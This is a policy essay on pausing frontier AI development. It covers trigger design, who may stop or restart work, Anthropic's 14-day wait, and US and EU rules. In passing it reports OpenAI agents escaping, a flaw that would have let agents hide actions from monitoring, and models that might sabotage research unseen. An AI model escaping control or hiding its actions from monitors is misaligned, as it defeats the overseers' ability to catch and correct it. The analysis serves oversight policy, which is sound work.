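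Small choices in how a test is run can decide whether the circuit breaker is triggered. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, and the trigger is a success rate of 50 per cent. A developer that gives the model one attempt per task will record about 10 per cent. One that gives it ten attempts, and counts the task as done if any succeeds, will record about 65 per cent. Both could defend their method, but only the second would have to stop. This can happen without dishonesty. Anthropic, for example, reported a lapse of this kind in its own tests in 2024.

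OpenAI's trigger for Astra reduces the temptation by putting the burden of proof on the developer. A weak test helps the developer if work may proceed unless tests show that the model is dangerous. But if work must stop unless tests can rule the danger out, a weak test keeps it stopped, which gives the developer a reason to test harder. The rule can still fail if the developer decides for itself what counts as ruling the danger out, or never asks whether the danger has been ruled out.

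The magnet effect suggests two further precautions. One is to make a stop near the threshold less disruptive, for example by restricting the riskiest work first and letting the rest continue, as OpenAI did with Astra. A developer that expects to lose a few weeks on some projects has less reason to avoid the trigger than one that expects to halt all its work for six months. The other is to publish the threshold but let an outside evaluator choose the tasks and the number of attempts. Everyone would know what level of ability leads to a stop, but the developer could not train or test around particular questions.

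The comparison with trading has limits. Investors rush to trade before a halt because they can't trade during it, and thousands of them compete to get out first. A developer approaching its own threshold competes with a handful of rivals, and may be the only one that knows how close it is. In August, OpenAI went against the magnet effect by stopping work and telling the public within a day of deciding that it could not rule out the danger. But a single company's decision, taken weeks after an embarrassing breach, is not much evidence of how developers will behave near the next threshold.

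### A needless stop or a missed one

Every trigger will sometimes stop safe work or let dangerous work continue. Schelling's rule for comparing two losses also applies here, so a developer should stop if the odds that the danger is real are higher than the loss from stopping safe work divided by the loss from letting dangerous work continue.

Suppose a false stop does as much harm as losing two weeks' work, and a missed stop as much as losing 98. The developer should then stop whenever the danger is more than 2 per cent likely. If a rival catches up and each week of delay becomes three times as harmful, the harm from a false stop rises from 2 to 6, and the developer needs to be almost 6 per cent sure before it stops. Competition therefore makes the developer demand more evidence, even if the danger hasn't changed. Fixing the trigger in advance prevents the developer from raising its threshold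 in this way.

A developer that acts on a false alarm does itself far less harm than a nuclear power would, so the developer can tolerate a trigger that goes off often, as long as each stop is short and narrow.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule fits this reasoning. Suppose the company's monitoring produces 200 top-priority alerts in a year, of which ten are real. Within half an hour, staff clear 90 per cent of the false alerts and none of the real ones. They then pause the 29 activities they haven't cleared, 19 of them needlessly. If they instead paused an activity only when they could confirm within half an hour that its alert was real, and did so for six of the ten, they would avoid all 19 needless pauses but leave four dangerous activities running. OpenAI's rule is better unless a needless pause does more than about a fifth as much harm as a missed danger.

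OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches, and the company has to run it continually to have a trigger at all. Monitoring can also miss things. According to Reuters, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Making a trigger more sensitive does not help if a model can switch off the monitoring it depends on.

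Frequent false alarms may also wear staff down. A team that has paused work needlessly 19 times may clear the next alert too quickly, and a manager may start asking for stronger evidence before pausing. Regularly publishing how many alerts were real and how long each pause lasted would show whether a trigger needs adjusting and make it harder to loosen quietly.

### Who may stop and who may restart

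Stopping and restarting need different rules. An employee who sees a problem may have only minutes to act, and a mistaken stop is easy to undo. A decision to restart can usually wait a day, but a mistaken restart may do serious damage, and the people who lost time during the stop will be impatient.

Suppose three teams each have a 60 per cent chance of spotting a real problem. If any one of them can stop the work, there is a 94 per cent chance that somebody does. If all three have to agree, the chance is 22 per cent. Letting any team stop the work also causes more needless stops. If each team has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 14 per cent.

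A restart, by contrast, should require all three teams to approve. If each team has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe restart, and the teams judge independently, the chance that all three do so is under 3 per cent, compared with 66 per cent that at least one does. Three teams in one company are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because they share managers, deadlines and shareholders. Giving an outside evaluator a vote on the restart would therefore add more protection than adding a fourth internal team.

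OpenAI's safeguards for the released version of Astra include monitoring that can automatically stop an action that looks unauthorised. Who can restart the model depends on the product. In ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. When another company's software runs the model directly, the task stops. A user who wants a job finished has much the same incentive as a developer who wants a launch, and may approve the action without much thought.

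In its own research, OpenAI decided when to restart and what counted as enough improvement. Its record since July suggests that a developer can easily restart too soon. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach were insufficient. The September escape came 23 days after the company restarted its largest training run. OpenAI considered it less serious than the July breach, and this time the monitoring system caught the problem within minutes, so the upgrades had helped, but not as much as the company thought it needed.

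Before the October restart, OpenAI used agents to attack its own defences. This is a better reset condition than a list of completed repairs, because the agents found flaws that no list would have contained. But how much a clean result shows depends on how long the agents kept trying after the last repair. If one attack in 20 would still succeed, 20 independent attacks would all fail about 36 per cent of the time, so a clean result would mean little. Bringing that chance below 5 per cent would take 59 failed attacks, and more if the agents kept trying similar methods. A developer can choose such a number before the test begins, when it doesn't yet know how many attempts a clean result will take.

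An exchange avoids this problem by resuming trading after a fixed time. Nobody has to prove that the panic is over, so there is no proof to manipulate, and traders can plan for the reopening. The drawback is that trading resumes even if nothing has improved, as it did in Shanghai on 7 January 2016. This is tolerable for a market, because the next trigger can stop trading again and traders can only arrive at a new price by trading. But a flaw in a developer's security will still be there after 15 minutes or two weeks unless someone repairs it.

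A developer therefore needs evidence of a repair, preferably from someone with nothing to gain from an early restart. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness they found that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published their findings. The September stop lasted at most 11 days, so evaluators could have checked the repairs in that time only if they already had access to the systems and knew what to test.

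## How long should a fixed waiting period be?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted a fixed waiting period, like a trading halt, for its own research. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

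### What stops and what continues

| | 14-day wait | Pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Research that uses the new model to improve later models | Pretraining of the next model |
| What can continue | Safety and security work with the new model, and any research with older models | Research, and work on existing models |
| How often it applies | After each model that advances the frontier | Once |
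| When it ends | After 14 days, though Anthropic may lengthen the period | In January at the earliest |

The exemption for safety and security work comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh also notes that Anthropic regards its voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Neither measure delays a product launch, although some news reports described the six weeks that way. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. It also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

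Amodei said the pretraining delay was mainly meant to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The shares closed almost 16 per cent higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

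Anthropic says it has used the time to move staff and repair its systems. It moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, Nolan reported. The company also put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters and fixed the 18,000 security problems mentioned earlier, many of which its own models found. Some of this work began months before the announcement, so it is hard to tell how much depended on the delay. The number of repairs also doesn't show how serious the problems were.

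### Slowing the loop

The 14-day wait adds a gap to each round of recursive self-improvement, between finishing one model and using it to build the next. If a round takes 180 days, the wait lengthens it by at most 8 per cent. If AI eventually cuts a round to 14 days, the same wait could double it. However fast research becomes, a developer that waits 14 days after each model can complete at most 26 rounds a year. A 60-day wait lowers the limit to six, and a 90-day wait lowers it to four. The pretraining delay has no such effect because it happens only once.

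There is already evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Its evaluators spent 11 weeks between August and October studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative estimate that AI help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

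The size of the acceleration is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other developers' models. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

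METR's estimates suggest that a 14-day wait would set Anthropic back only a little for now. Suppose its models used to improve by one unit a day and now improve by two, with AI help supplying 0.8 of the extra unit. If Anthropic gave up all AI help for 14 days, it would lose 11.2 units, or less than six days' progress at the current pace. During the wait it gives up only its newest model, so it would probably lose less, unless that model is a very large improvement over the older ones.

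A fixed waiting period will give up more progress if AI does more of the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks AI already does a great deal of it. She works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so she reasons that methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of progress. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. If this computing power matters as much as researchers' labour, the labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find, but calls it very uncertain.

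### How much can testers find in 14 days?

Suppose a new model has one serious problem, and testers have the same chance of finding it each day until they do. If they take 60 days on average, the chance that they find it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/60), where e is about 2.718. Sixty days is plausible, since testers needed two months to find some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities. The first row of the table shows the result under these assumptions, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

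| Assumption | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers take 60 days on average | 21% | 63% | 78% |
| Four times as much testing | 61% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Half of all problems appear only in wide use | 10% | 32% | 39% |
| Testers must also leave ten days for a repair | 6% | 57% | 74% |

Adding testers helps most when the wait is short. With 4.3 times as much testing, 14 days would be as good as 60, and with 6.4 times as much, as good as 90. AI agents might do the extra work. If they sped up testing tenfold, as Cotra thinks they may have done for research, 14 days would be enough to find the problem 90 per cent of the time. But people still have to judge the results, and some tests can't be split among testers. If a fault appears only near the end of a task that takes the model 20 days, testers can't find it in 14 days, however many there are.

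Internal testing can't reveal a problem that appears only in wide use, no matter how long it lasts or how many testers take part. If half of all problems appear only in wide use, even endless internal testing will miss that half. Staff noticed the trouble with OpenAI's GPT-4o update within days of millions of people starting to use it, so a small public trial may be more useful than another month of internal tests.

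The 14-day wait has a similar problem because it forbids the use that Anthropic most needs to understand. A model that cuts corners only when doing AI research might behave well in every other test, and the problem would first appear on day 15, when the wait ends. The exemption for safety research helps because that work is similar and staff can watch how the model does it. The exemption also gives safety researchers two weeks with the new model before their colleagues can use it to build a stronger one, much as Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos.

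A short wait does worst in the last row of the table. If a repair takes ten days, testers with a 14-day limit have only four days to find the problem. A model may also have several problems. If it had ten, each as hard to find as the one in the example, 14 days of testing would uncover about two on average, and 90 days would uncover almost eight. The chance of finding all ten in 90 days would be 8 per cent.

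### Fourteen days alone, 60 to 90 together

Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and let an agency extend the wait substantially. The wait at his own company, Anthropic, is at most a quarter of that initial period. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times presented the gap as a sign of the pressure that investors and competition put on AI companies. The proposed law might cover fewer models, however, because it would apply to those with "significantly greater" capabilities, while Anthropic's rule covers any model that advances the frontier.

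A developer could sincerely prefer a long wait for everyone and a short one for itself. Suppose that missing the problem in the example would do as much harm as losing 210 days. On the first day, testers have a 1 in 60 chance of finding it, so that day's testing is worth 3.5 days of delay. Each further day is worth less, because they are more likely to have found the problem already. If every developer waits, and each day of testing means only one day of delay, testing is worth continuing for about 75 days. If a developer waits alone, it also falls behind its rivals. If that makes each day of waiting as harmful to it as 2.8 days of delay, it should stop after about 13 days.

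The example uses invented numbers and gives the harm from a missed problem the same weight in both cases. A developer that gave more weight to harm outside the company would wait longer. The example still shows how competition can shorten a wait without anyone changing their mind about the danger.

### Would the wait make a difference?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, could hardly find words for how inadequate he thought a 14-day wait was. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of models before it can no longer stop them. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 360 and 540 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever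 its rivals do, and he objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait alone.

Häggström's calculation assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that all progress stops during each wait. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used a model of AI progress to make a more detailed estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He predicts that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout a rapid advance in AI, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are middle values from very wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

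In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay has much less effect. It pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate, because research continues during the delay and Anthropic can still prepare a better training run for January. Amodei could still call the delay very substantial because he was comparing it with his company's lead over its rivals, and a delay can use up much of that lead while barely postponing dangerous capabilities. The delay was mainly meant to protect the weights and improve alignment, and Lifland's figure doesn't measure either.

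Zvi Mowshowitz has a more basic objection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he disputes that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks small, and calls even the standard Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". He had already written, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that naively extrapolating from METR's findings could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If he is right about both, a wait of a few weeks would not be enough, though he accepts that the estimates may be wrong or a bottleneck may slow progress.

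The best argument for starting with 14 days is that Anthropic has to learn how to run a waiting period. Lifland thinks the practice is valuable and calls the effect of even this short wait "non-negligible", though he wants a longer one. Staff use the same models for coding, safety work and capability research, so somebody has to decide which projects count as capability research and keep the new model out of them. Anthropic also has to decide when training has ended, since developers often keep improving a model, and whether a series of small updates can together count as an advance of the frontier. It is better to find the gaps in such a rule before models can build their successors without people.

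A short wait is also easier to keep than a promise to stop, which Anthropic made in 2023 and later dropped. Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But an experiment is as easy to end as to extend. The temptation to end it will be greatest when AI is speeding up research the most, which is also when the wait would do the most good.

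### A number of days or a safety bar

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, says developers need "enough time" to meet a safety bar. On this view, the waiting period should last as long as the work takes, which might be a week for a model with no serious problems and a year for one with ten.

People can check whether a developer has kept to a fixed waiting period. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's systems needs to know only when training ended and which projects used the model in the next 14 days. Nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is. Johnson reports that Anthropic has already given such access to METR, SecureBio and Accenture. A fixed period also gives rivals a date to plan around.

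But a developer can wait out the full period without testing the model, and then the chance of finding the problem is zero whether the wait is 14 days or 90. The end of the wait may also become a deadline. If the wait is 14 days, researchers who want the new model will plan to start using it on day 15, and a tester who needs until day 20 will have to argue for delaying them. Drug reviewers facing similar deadlines seem to have rushed.

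A safety bar avoids both problems, since a developer can't meet it just by waiting. Amodei would apply one to the whole industry, blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. He prefers this to limits on computing power because it rewards companies for inventing better safeguards.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that developers may spend on AI research. He argues that judgements about whether a model is safe enough will be contested because people know so little about how to measure the risk. A developer in a hurry can also repeat a test until the model passes. If an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of passing by luck, it has a 59 per cent chance of passing at least once in four attempts. The developer may then report only the pass, or decide that the standard was too high.

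How well a bar works therefore depends on whether anyone can measure what it requires. "No known way for an outsider to copy the weights" is fairly easy to test by hiring people to try. "The model will not undermine the research it helps with" is much harder to test. A minimum wait is most useful for requirements like that, because it at least gives doubters time to look for problems.

Anthropic's measures already include both kinds of rule. The 14-day wait is a fixed period, while the pause on new releases lasts until the filters are good enough. The pretraining delay combines the two, lasting at least six weeks and continuing if progress is unsatisfactory. This is the soundest of the three designs because Anthropic can't end the delay early by declaring success, and can't start pretraining just because six weeks have passed. Its weakness is that Anthropic itself judges whether progress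 is satisfactory, after weeks in which its rivals have kept training.

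## Can governments set the timetable?

Amodei would accept a much longer wait if it were required by law than the one Anthropic keeps on its own, because a law would make its American rivals wait too. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gets 12 if it releases while its rival waits, 10 if both wait, 4 if both release and 0 if it waits alone. If a government forbids early release and can enforce the ban, both developers wait and get 10, without having to trust each other or guess each other's launch dates.

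A large enough fine can have the same effect. A fine of 3 would work like the unconditional promise discussed earlier, so each developer would still need some trust in the other. With a fine of 5, waiting is better whatever the rival does (10 against 7, and 0 against −1). Real fines may be far too small. California's frontier AI law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which would hardly deter a company that expected to earn $50 million by launching two weeks early. A power to block the launch works better because it prevents the company from earning the $50 million.

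### What a national rule leaves out

A country can regulate the models that foreign companies sell to its citizens, but not what those companies train or use at home. Suppose American developers lead a Chinese rival by 120 days, and the rival never waits. If American law keeps each new model from customers for 60 days while research continues, the lead in products falls to 60 days and stays there. If the law also stops work on the next model for those 60 days, the Americans lose 60 days with every model, and their lead is gone after two models.

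A rule on release sets a country back less in an international race than a rule on development. But it does nothing about a dangerous model that a company's staff are already using internally. An agreement with China would reduce the disadvantage of a rule on development, but Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

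A national rule can also miss developers at home. The Great American AI Act, an earlier federal draft, covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A well-funded start-up with few sales could have built a frontier model without having to follow the rules.

### A voluntary review with secret rules

On 2 June 2026, President Trump set up a US federal review of new AI models with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".

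Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", which the two can choose together. The order doesn't specify how long these partners should have the model before the public does. Coverage depends only on hacking ability, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't bring a model under the order.

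Agencies had 60 days to design the review. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished, but it did not release the document or disclose the testing metrics or the start date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It also would not say who had seen the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

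The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance, but Hess (2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*) questioned whether the review was truly voluntary. Lawyers at Skadden noted that the order contains no penalty for not taking part, but thought a company that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The government can also stop a release, as it showed when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

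Secrecy limits how much the review can relieve the time pressure of the race. A developer that knew its rival had just begun a 30-day review could safely spend those 30 days on its own tests. If it doesn't know whether the rival has submitted a model, or when the review ends, it still has to guess the rival's launch date.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

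- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and none of its four layers is a waiting period. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), which also notes that the accord leaves room for later laws.

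*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline may get auditors into companies sooner, but they will need time to learn how each company works. METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks on their study of Anthropic.

### State and European deadlines

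California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply with the act.

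| Rule | Before or at release | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a report on the new model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Report within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching a computing threshold, complete a safety framework at least two weeks before release, and normally send a report on the model by release | Report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

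None of these rules makes a developer wait for an answer. A company can publish its report in California, or send it to the Commission, and release the model the same day. The deadlines still help a little, because staff have to finish a risk assessment before reporting on it. The European notice is the most useful for timing. It depends on the computing power used in training, so the Commission may learn about a model months before its launch.

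The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Such an order comes too late if the developer has already published the model's weights.

California's law also affects promises that developers make in advance. A large developer that changes its safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change, so it can weaken a promise and tell the public a month later. The law's effect may depend largely on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, predicts that California's choices will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

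### Three proposals in Congress

By September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December there were three major proposals for frontier models, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

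| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |
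| Limits on the pace of development | No direct limits | No direct limits | The regulator may set them |

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official, which suggests the present review is less voluntary than the June order implies.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model before internal use as well as before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could limit how fast a developer's models improve or how much computing power and other resources go into building them. A developer that used up a year's permitted improvement in eight months would have to wait four months before going further. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated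 AI research.

The draft's main weakness is its start date. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost at once, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. OpenAI took about nine months to go from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Jacobs described hers as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This is a change from earlier drafts. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the original FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would also have overridden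 state AI laws. If states keep their powers, a large state could require a longer wait than the federal government does, and a developer that wanted a single national launch would have to observe the longest wait.

### Amodei's version

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to airliners, which need a regulator's approval before they can carry passengers. He proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model with unacceptable risks. He would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

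The draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers seems to have been weaker. After *Politico* published a leaked copy in October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Amodei's November essay goes further than his earlier one by adding speed limits on recursive self-improvement and the industry-wide safety bar described above. But he calls the proposal an early outline, and the leaked draft is a reason to judge it by the text of any resulting bill.

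### When the review period ends without a decision

Any law that sets a deadline for reviewers has to specify what happens if they miss it. Suppose five developers each submit a model every month, or 60 a year, and one team needs 30 days to review each. An agency with three teams can review about 36 a year, so it can't finish the other 24 on time. Suppose also that one model in 20 is dangerous.

| If there is no decision in time | What happens to the 24 models | Who is under pressure |
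|---|---|---|
| The developer may release | About 23 safe models and one dangerous one reach the public | Reviewers, who must find any problem before the deadline |
| The developer may not release | All 24 stay back, though about 23 are safe | Developers, who lose sales until they get an answer |
| The agency may extend the review | They join a queue that would take eight months to clear by the end of the year | Nobody has a firm deadline |

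With these numbers, automatic refusal is better than automatic approval if releasing a dangerous model does more than 19 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. That is plausible for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but much less so for a small update to a writing assistant.

Automatic approval also gives developers a reason to stall. A company could send incomplete documents and answer questions slowly, so that reviewers would have to approve or refuse the model with little evidence. Drug reviewers seem to have made worse decisions near their deadlines, even though drugs were not approved automatically when a deadline passed. The law could reduce stalling by starting the clock only when the documents are complete and pausing it while the developer owes an answer.

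Automatic refusal instead gives the developer a reason to answer the agency's questions quickly and thoroughly, but the agency loses little by being slow. Developers would complain to politicians, who might press the reviewers to approve.

An agency that can extend its own deadline may keep doing so. Suppose an official expects 100 units of blame if an approved model causes a disaster, and 1 unit for each extension. If the chance of disaster is 2 per cent, approving the model carries 2 units of expected blame, so extending looks better. It will look better again when the extension ends, unless testing has brought the chance below 1 per cent. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days has this problem, because the agency could extend it substantially. Extensions would be harder to misuse if the agency could grant only one and had to publish the question it still needed to answer.

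In the United States, companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead. Officials can generally extend the wait once by demanding more information, and the second waiting period starts when the companies have supplied it. To block the merger after that, officials have to go to court.

The FDA uses different defaults for different risks. A company can usually begin human trials of a new drug 30 days after applying, unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. Trials involve few people, and the company can stop them. A law on frontier models could make the same distinction. If reviewers missed their deadline, a developer could let selected users access the model on its own servers, but would still need approval to release the model widely or publish its weights.

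The current proposals imply different defaults. Under the June order, a developer can go ahead after the government's 30 days because nothing in the order lets officials refuse. Under a licensing system such as the MONITOR Act's, a developer without an answer has no licence, so the default is refusal unless the law provides otherwise. Under a power to block, as in the FRONTIER Act, the developer can release until someone uses that power. Amodei's safety bar would make refusal the default, since the developer would have to show that its safeguards had kept up.

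### Can an agency keep up?

The default matters only for models that reviewers haven't finished reviewing in time. With five teams instead of three, the agency in the example could review all 60 models on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a proposed approval requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

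Andrew Freedman of Fathom thinks that rules fixed in law will always lag behind the technology. In a statement published by Capitol Releases when Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act, Freedman called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that would answer for real-world results. Private verifiers could hire faster and pay more than a government agency. But if developers choose and pay them, a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one. The government could avoid this by assigning verifiers to developers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for government testing to be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry.

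Large companies may have too much influence over either kind of reviewer. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big developers had seen the federal framework while open-source developers were largely left out. Companies that know the tests can prepare for them, and a company with older products to sell can survive a long review more easily than a start-up with one model. Publishing the rules would remove part of this advantage, though the test questions could stay secret.

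Officials might also treat companies unequally. Basu describes Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters. If an official's silence counted as refusal, the official could punish a company like Anthropic by not answering. A right to appeal to a court after a fixed time would make this harder.

Industry groups also object that outside audits could expose trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice raised this concern about auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier federal draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The risk is real because an audit gives more people access to valuable information. The June order already makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and security requirements, and a law could penalize violations.

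### Lost benefits and lost ground

A delay also keeps useful models from people who need them. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a year. Holding it back for 60 days would mean about 164 more deaths. If the review had a 1 per cent chance of preventing an accident that would kill 20,000 people, it would save 200 lives on average, which would narrowly justify the delay. The review would be easier to justify if hospitals could use the model while testing continued. If the agency added another 60 days without learning anything, the delay would do more harm than good.

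The objection to slowing AI development that has most influenced American policy is that the United States would lose ground to China. It is strongest against a rule that stops development after every model. But developers can also lose a lead by moving so fast that they fail to protect their models. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival steals the weights and catches up at once. On average, they keep a lead of three months. Spending two months on security would shorten their lead to four months, but they would still keep more than three months on average if it cut the chance of theft below 25 per cent. This is one reason Amodei's proposal includes security standards.

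### Are officials under less pressure?

Government reviewers are in one respect better placed than executives to insist on another week of tests, because they do not lose sales when one American company launches before another. But they may worry about losing to another country, and companies can use that worry to argue for shorter reviews.

The June order is an example. Trump was due to sign an earlier version in May but pulled it amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. On 21 May he said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The revised order he signed 12 days later cut the government's access period from 90 days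 to 30. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR called this a minor win for the technology industry.

The government cut its own review time by two-thirds before it had reviewed any models under the order. The reported reason was competition, not evidence that testers needed less time, though this doesn't prove that 90 days would have been better.

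A president can change an executive order in a day, but changing a law takes a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI advances much faster. That delay is a serious problem when Congress is trying to write the first rule, but once a minimum review period is law, it would make it harder for a president or a company to shorten the period because a rival was about to launch.

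## Can rivals slow down together without a rush to restart?

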